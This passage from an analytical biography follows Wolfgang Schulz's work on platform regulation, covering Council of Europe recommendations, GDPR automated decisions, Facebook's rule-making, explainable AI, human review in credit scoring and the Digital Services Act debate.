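MSI-NET finished its draft on 19 September 2017, three months after the hearing. The ministers' deputies adopted the final text on 7 March 2018 as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018). The recommendation is non-binding guidance on how governments should meet their existing obligations, chiefly under the European Convention on Human Rights.

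Under the recommendation, states should:

- assess the effects on human rights before they pass a law on intermediaries;
- obtain an order from a court or another independent authority when they demand the removal of content, with some exceptions;
- avoid any general duty on companies to monitor what users post;
- keep sanctions proportionate, and avoid complaint procedures that reward the removal of lawful content, for example through deadlines that are too short;
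- guarantee people a remedy, which can include restoring a post.

The text bases companies' own responsibility on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. It says they should publish their rules in plain language, regularly assess their effect on human rights and tell users what they have removed and why. Moderators should have training and enough time to assess content, and a human should review automated decisions where appropriate. Users should have access to an impartial complaints procedure and keep the right to go to court.

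The wording changed in the six months before adoption, as a comparison with the draft, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017x)xx of the Committee of Ministers to member states* (2017), makes clear:

| Subject | Draft, September 2017 | Adopted text, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to remove content | From a court or independent authority; the law must define any exceptions | Same rule, but not for content that is illegal in any context, or for some urgent measures |
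| Automated monitoring | "unable to assess context properly" | Has a "limited ability to assess context" at present |
| Sanctions on companies | Disproportionate ones are likely to restrict lawful content | States should ensure that sanctions are proportionate, for the same reason |

The first two changes give governments and companies more discretion, while the third turns an observation into a duty. In several places the draft's "must" also became "should".

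The warning about short deadlines was in both versions of the recommendation, and it fits the NetzDG closely. Schulz called the warning crucial in his 2018 analysis and used it to argue against the law, noting that he had chaired the committee that drafted the recommendation. The recommendation is therefore not independent support for his view. It was not his opinion alone, however, since Kettemann was the rapporteur, more than half the committee's members represented governments, and the ministers' deputies made the final decision. Schulz had already told the Bundestag that the committee was coming to regard appeal procedures as good practice.

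### Rules that enforce themselves

A filter that blocks a post enforces a rule without a police officer or a judge. Schulz had written about this kind of enforcement more generally with Kevin Dankert, a colleague at the HBI, in *'Governance by Things' as a challenge to regulation by law* (2016). The paper starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that software regulates behaviour online much as law does. Laws, social norms and contracts set out what people should do and are backed by the threat of sanctions, while code determines what people are able to do.

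One of their examples is the freelance platform Upwork, which introduced a worldwide minimum wage by changing its software so that some users could not enter a rate below four dollars an hour. Germany had needed years of political struggle to get a minimum wage. Upwork's change took effect at once, but it pushed some low-skilled workers out of the market, and no parliament had voted on it.

Schulz and Dankert argue that this kind of power is moving into the physical world as everyday objects acquire sensors and software, and they call the result "governance by things". A driver can ignore a seat belt law and risk a fine, but she cannot drive a car that will not start until she buckles up. This makes enforcement nearly perfect, but it also prevents people from breaking a rule for a good reason and explaining afterwards, as a driver with a jammed buckle might want to do when fleeing a fire.

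Self-driving cars raise a related problem. When a human driver can only choose whom to hit, criminal law need not say in advance what she should do, because a court can excuse her later, but a manufacturer has to program an answer beforehand. In a survey that Schulz and Dankert discuss, people tended to favour cars that minimise deaths, but potentially less so when their own car might sacrifice them. Schulz and Dankert think the law should accompany the making of such rules so that the public can debate them. They add that a legal duty on drivers to sacrifice themselves would most likely violate the German constitution.

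They conclude that governance by things calls for "second-order regulation", meaning law that regulates how these built-in rules are made. This resembles co-regulation, but an industry body hears arguments and can reconsider a case, whereas a device applies its rule until someone rewrites the software.

### Automated decisions and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, was an early attempt to regulate decisions made by software. Schulz and Stephan Dreyer, his co-author on the earlier platform study, examined it for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Their study was published in German in April 2018 and in English as *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (Dreyer and Schulz, 2019).

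Article 22 of the regulation bans decisions that software makes from personal data without human involvement, but only if they have legal or similarly serious consequences for the person. If a bank employee signs off on the computer's recommendations, the article may not apply, even if she approves nearly all of them. The article also has broad exceptions, above all where the person consents, and someone who needs a loan will usually consent.

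When an exception applies, people still have the right to learn that software made the decision and roughly how it works, and to ask for a human to look at the case. They cannot inspect the system itself, and neither can independent experts on their behalf.

The main criticism concerns harm that no individual can see. In the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *General Data Protection Regulation Falls Short of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, Schulz calls the regulation "blind to the incorrect evaluation or systematic discrimination of entire groups". Suppose a company's software rejects 60 of 100 male applicants and 80 of 100 equally qualified women. One of the rejected women asks for an explanation and learns that a gap in her CV counted against her. That explanation may be true, but none of the 80 rejected women can see from her own file that the software unfairly rejected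 more women than men.

Some harms go beyond any one group. If most employers buy the same software, an applicant it misjudges is shut out by all of them, whereas a variety of systems would give her other chances. Dreyer and Schulz therefore treat the diversity of systems as a goal in its own right. Data protection law is poorly suited to achieving that goal because it regulates data processing, while the greater risk, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU’s GDPR*, lies in the decisions that follow.

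Dreyer and Schulz still saw the regulation as an improvement. It obliges companies to assess risks in advance and to build in data protection from the start, which can protect groups indirectly. They suggested extending these risk assessments to systems that the rules on automated decisions leave out, and having data protection authorities inform the public about social injustices. Other proposals went beyond data protection:

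- outside experts could examine a system in confidence, so that the company keeps its trade secrets;
- competition and consumer law could get faulty systems corrected faster;
- antitrust law could help to keep systems diverse, as could media law where they influence public opinion.

Confidential inspection is the most useful of these for the job applications, because an inspector could compare all 200 results. The proposals are less clear about who would pay for inspections and what would trigger them.

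### The committee on automated data processing and AI

The algorithms study from MSI-NET was the starting point for another Council of Europe committee, MSI-AUT, which worked on automated data processing and AI in 2018 and 2019. Schulz was vice-chair this time. The Council of Europe's *Committee Members* (2018) lists Luukas Ilves of the Lisbon Council, a think tank, as chair. Joe McNamee and Pierluigi Perri were co-rapporteurs for the recommendation, and Karen Yeung, a law professor in Birmingham, was rapporteur for a study on AI and responsibility.

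The Council of Europe's web page *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing* lists four results of the committee's work: the study on responsibility, a study on defamation law across borders, a declaration on the power of algorithms to manipulate people, and Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The Committee of Ministers adopted the declaration in February 2019. The experts finished their draft of the recommendation in November 2019, and the digital rights group Access Now welcomed it "with great enthusiasm" in *Algorithmic accountability*.

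The draft covered much more than Article 22 of the GDPR does. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020), it defined an algorithmic system as any application that performs tasks such as gathering, sorting or classifying data, often using mathematical models. That definition includes software that only ranks job applicants for a human to choose from. Unlike the GDPR, however, the recommendation is not binding, so a rejected applicant cannot rely on it in court.

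## Platform rules, AI and human oversight, 2020 to 2026

The NetzDG dealt with illegal posts, but platforms also delete posts and suspend users under their own rules. "For a long time this was a black box," Schulz said of how companies make these rules. He was quoted in *Setting communication rules for 2.7 billion people*, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's announcement of a study of Facebook.

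### How Facebook makes a rule

Matthias Kettemann, the rapporteur from Schulz's Council of Europe committee, had since moved to the HBI. He did the fieldwork and wrote up the results with Schulz in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (Kettemann and Schulz, 2020). According to the paper, Facebook let Kettemann sit in on the Product Policy team, which drafts the platform's Community Standards, for a week in late August 2019. He also interviewed staff, read documents and followed meetings online until November. He took 751 numbered notes and tracked fifteen rule changes at once. Because he is an internet lawyer, he worked from a guide drafted beforehand, which was meant to stop him from reading law into what he saw.

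The HBI paid for the study. Facebook checked the text for confidential information before publication and asked for no cuts. But other researchers cannot see the notes under the agreement with the company, which is a weakness because much of the evidence consists of short remarks by unnamed employees.

Facebook's rules had grown quickly. In 2009 the guidance for moderators filled about a page, and one employee remembered it as a list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people". By 2019 a change to the rules went through a long procedure, which began with what staff called signals, such as a social trend or feedback from moderators. A coordinator introduced the topic at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 people at headquarters and about 75 in other offices. Working groups then read the research, consulted campaign groups and academics, and asked senior management for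 its view. The Forum weighed the options and decided, and Facebook published the minutes.

Law played a strikingly small part in Facebook's rule-making. Even employees with a background in human rights did not cite specific human rights norms in the meetings Kettemann attended, and people seldom tied their concerns to national law. They argued from existing rules and wanted new ones to be simple enough for moderators to apply. In its stated values, Facebook put "voice", users' ability to speak, first, and allowed limits on it to protect authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. "We are making rules up," one employee said. Kettemann and Schulz concluded that Facebook was building a largely self-contained legal order, and that these rules had become part of what it sells.

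Kettemann and Schulz thought Facebook's consultations were sincere. But Facebook chose whom to consult, returned to people who had been useful before and asked them for further names, so the group changed less and less. It leaned towards human rights experts, and Kettemann and Schulz worried that this could favour individual freedoms over social rights. At least once, some of the organisations consulted seemed unable to follow the details of a draft rule. Facebook usually kept the organisations' names confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how balanced the group was.

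Kettemann never heard anyone use a commercial argument for or against a rule. He and Schulz concede that staff may have absorbed the company's interests or discussed them elsewhere. They did not study the rules on advertising in depth, and they could not establish when Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders stepped in. Kettemann's observation deserves little weight, because staff had a reason not to talk about revenue in front of a visitor, and the decisions with the most money at stake are the most likely to have gone to the leadership. Kettemann and Schulz call the study a snapshot that does not allow generalisation.

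National courts disagreed about how far to respect such private rules. American courts had refused to make platforms restore deleted posts. A growing number of German courts held that Facebook generally may not remove lawful opinions, or must at least treat its users equally. German law had begun to change since 2017, when Schulz told the Bundestag that platforms generally had no duty to carry anyone's content.

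Facebook's procedure had the industry's part of the co-regulation that Schulz had long recommended, with consultation and published minutes, but no legal framework or supervisor. The company was about to add an Oversight Board of independent experts who could overrule it on individual posts, and Kettemann and Schulz planned to study the board next. In 2023 they edited *Platform://Democracy*, a collection on platform power and the potential of social media councils, which are outside bodies that advise a platform on its rules or review its decisions.

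### The Ethics of Digitalisation

Moderators use software to help apply these rules, and this practice was the first topic of a larger project, "The Ethics of Digitalisation". The Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, which Schulz had helped to start, ran the project from August 2020 to February 2022. HIIG coordinated the work with the HBI, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Digital Asia Hub. The Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, gave around one million euros, according to the German science news service idw.

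The project's main format was the research sprint, in which young researchers from different countries and disciplines work on one practical problem for a few weeks. In the first, thirteen fellows from nine countries met online for ten weeks and wrote three policy briefs on AI in content moderation, idw reported. In all, the project held eight sprints and shorter "clinics" with more than 150 participants, according to the Bundespräsident's *Completion of the project The Ethics of Digitalisation* (2022). Germany's federal president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, was the project's patron. At the closing event in his official residence, he discussed the findings' political relevance with Schulz and three other guests.

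A five-day clinic on explainable AI led to the project's most useful text for lawyers. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but neither the regulation nor the commentaries on it spell out what that means. Asghari, Birner and colleagues, in *What to explain when explaining is difficult* (2022), tried to work it out from the standpoints of law, design and computer science. Schulz was one of thirteen authors. They suggest starting with three questions:

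- Who needs to understand what in this situation?
- What can anyone explain about this system?
- What should the explanation look like for the people affected?

For the lawyers, what an explanation must contain depends largely on its purpose. It must enable a person to challenge the decision, so it has to cover the structure and sequence of the data processing, but not every technical detail. Developers mostly want information that helps them find faults in their model, which is of little use to a rejected borrower.

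To explain a complex model, developers often build a simpler one that imitates it. The simpler model may attribute a loan rejection to low income when the original reacted to a combination of income, age and address. The borrower then gets a clear but partly wrong explanation, and may spend her appeal arguing about her salary. Asghari and colleagues ask whether such methods explain a decision or merely justify it. They would rather have developers document the input data and design choices from the start, and test explanations on the people who will receive them. They also want a bigger role for advocacy groups, which can look at a model's limits as a whole.

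The three disciplines never agreed on one definition. HIIG's *Explaining AI*, an article on the report, describes documentation as the minimum, but probably not enough for an appeal. The European Court of Justice has since ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how.

### What a human reviewer adds to a credit decision

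An explanation helps after a decision, while the other common safeguard, a "human in the loop", has a person take part in making it. Schulz leads a HIIG project on this idea, again with funding from the Stiftung Mercator, according to *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a report for the financial sector by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025). The project consists of four case studies, the first of which is about consumer credit in Germany.

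The academic version, *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025), appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Schulz is the last of its seven authors. The team asked which factors significantly affect the human in the loop and the quality of the decision. For a bank, a good decision is at least profitable, legal and unlikely to end in default. The team also counted other standards, such as freedom from discrimination.

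The team worked in three rounds, starting with a first search of the literature, followed by a round table with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, and then interviews with 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the rest included debt counsellors, lawyers and people from the financial regulator and Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau. After each round, the team refined a model of who and what takes part in a loan decision and derived the influencing factors from it.

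The study covers loans of up to about one million euros. The bank's software combines the customer's account data with an outside credit score and shows a green, yellow or red light. If the light is green, the front-desk advisor should generally approve the loan, and if it is red, she should reject it. If it is yellow, a risk analyst examines the case individually and can decide largely independently of the software.

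One advisor described a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment and would start receiving his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income, so a person had to recognize that the loan was sound. Züger and colleagues call this the "special case handling role" and add it to nine roles described by the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues. They also broaden Crootof's "resilience role", in which a human takes over when the machine fails, to include the yellow light, where the machine works properly but its result is uncertain.

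Human judgement can also hurt customers. In another example, a colleague wanted to turn down a financially sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector.

Some of the factors come from outside, such as a shortage of skilled staff, the law and the bank's business strategy. Seven concern the advisor and the analyst directly:

- contact with applicants, which helps the advisor to correct mistakes and notice unusual cases;
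- the analyst's latitude to reassess a case instead of following the software;
- how well both understand the scoring system;
- incentives, since a bonus for the volume of loans encourages more risk than a bonus for accurate forecasts;
- the bank's error culture, because someone who fears punishment for one bad loan is less willing to deviate from the recommendation;
- experience, which speeds up decisions but can turn into unthinking routine;
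- whether they see themselves as the real experts or regard the machine as more objective.

Another seven factors concern the technology. Data quality matters, as does an interface that can represent unusual personal circumstances. Staff need to know whether the system follows fixed rules or learned its patterns from data. The other four factors are supervision of the system, its ability to pass on special cases, the complexity of the decision, and whether the bank records the system's errors and learns from them.

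Advisors called the software AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules the bank had set. Some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated its abilities. People who think the software is intelligent would find it hard to notice when its rules don't fit.

Züger and colleagues therefore recommend that someone in the bank oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved, and that customers learn which criteria count. Their other two recommendations draw on what already works. A system should be able to call in a human when it is uncertain, and staff should be allowed to bypass it when a case does not fit. The team also warns that if nobody at the bank helps with an online application and the form has no free text field, the applicant unknowingly becomes the last human in the loop.

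These findings rest on what experts said about their work. The team did not watch decisions being made or compare mixed decisions with fully automated ones, so it cannot say how often an analyst improves on the traffic light. This would be hard to measure anyway, because a bank finds out whether the loans it granted were repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The examples of good human judgement also come largely from people whose jobs depend on it. The list of factors is best read as an unranked checklist.

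### The law on human oversight

Dreyer and Schulz noted in 2018 that an employee's signature might take a computer's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Court of Justice has made this harder by holding, in a case about Schufa, that Article 22 can apply even when a human formally decides, if that decision "draws strongly" on the automated result. Züger and colleagues take this to mean that merely accepting a recommendation does not count as human review.

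The EU's AI Act is more specific, requiring developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its results and stop it. Companies that use such AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Software that assesses a private person's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk.

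These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the Act may not cover the banks' own software, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The credit study also suggests that a power to override is not enough, since an analyst whose employer punishes every deviation that goes wrong will seldom use it.

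### Is the Digital Services Act censorship?

Schulz had followed the DSA since the European Commission's draft, which he discussed in a 2021 article with Kettemann and Martin Fertmann. In 2024 he co-wrote a legal commentary on the act. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give reasons for their moderation decisions, assess risks to society and offer effective ways to complain.

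In February 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned of digital censorship in Europe. That July, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee claimed in the title of a report that the DSA "compels global censorship". Kettemann and Schulz replied in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in March 2026. HIIG's *This is not censorship!* (2026), a short notice with the same headline as their article, describes it as being about unjustified attacks on the act. The two men argue their case more fully in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), published in July.

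The critics have a better case than the word "censorship" suggests, because the DSA can lead companies to delete lawful posts without any official ordering it. The law allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the "systemic risks" that large platforms must reduce include harm to civic debate and elections, which lawful speech can also cause. A company that does not know what will satisfy the regulator therefore has reason to remove too much. If it also applies one set of rules worldwide, Americans lose posts because of a European law, and there is no official order for a court to strike down.

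Kettemann and Schulz begin by arguing that the DSA does not provide for censorship, which in German law means state control of what the media may publish before they publish it. That is correct, but it doesn't address an argument about pressure after publication. Their complaint about double standards doesn't address it either, although they give a good example. The chairman of the American broadcasting regulator had publicly pressed Disney to take the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air.

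They are more convincing on how the act works. "Trusted flaggers", the organisations whose reports platforms must review promptly, cannot delete anything, because the platform still decides. Users have a clear right to challenge a removal, which the NetzDG originally lacked. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on Elon Musk's platform X in December 2025 was for transparency failures.

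They also concede that platforms remove too much lawful content, and they partly blame the kind of lopsided penalties that Schulz had criticised in the NetzDG. They propose that regulators tell platforms that careless deletion can itself be a systemic risk. Yet they also call excessive removal evidence of the platforms' private power, which fits poorly with their explanation, because lawmakers share responsibility for the deletions if the law creates the incentive.

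Supervision is the other weak point, because the European Commission, which proposes laws and pursues policies of its own, supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. The question about distance from the state that Schulz raised over the NetzDG therefore applies here too. Kettemann and Schulz come close to making this point when they warn that risk management could become a way for the state to steer speech indirectly, and they call on researchers to help prevent platform oversight from being used in this way.

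### Posts and public work

Besides his posts in Hamburg and Berlin and his UNESCO Chair, Schulz heads the board of TIDE, Hamburg's citizens' and educational channel, and is a trustee of #UseTheNews, a news literacy initiative. According to his September 2026 profile at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, he also coordinates a group on content in the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network. The profile still lists him as chair of the German Commission for UNESCO's committee on communication and information, but HIIG lists this as a past position. In 2021 he presented the Commission's board with a study that assessed Germany using UNESCO's indicators for a free and open internet.

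Schulz has spoken about AI mainly as a matter of regulation and democracy. He took part in a webinar on the European Commission's White Paper on AI in May 2020 and spoke on AI and democracy at a French-German-Japanese symposium that November. In March 2023 he spoke about algorithmic decisions in law at a Berlin event on whether AI can do justice. In April 2025 he lectured on the EU's regulation of AI and platforms at Yale Law School, and the next day he discussed the future of free speech with members of the American Council on Germany in New York.
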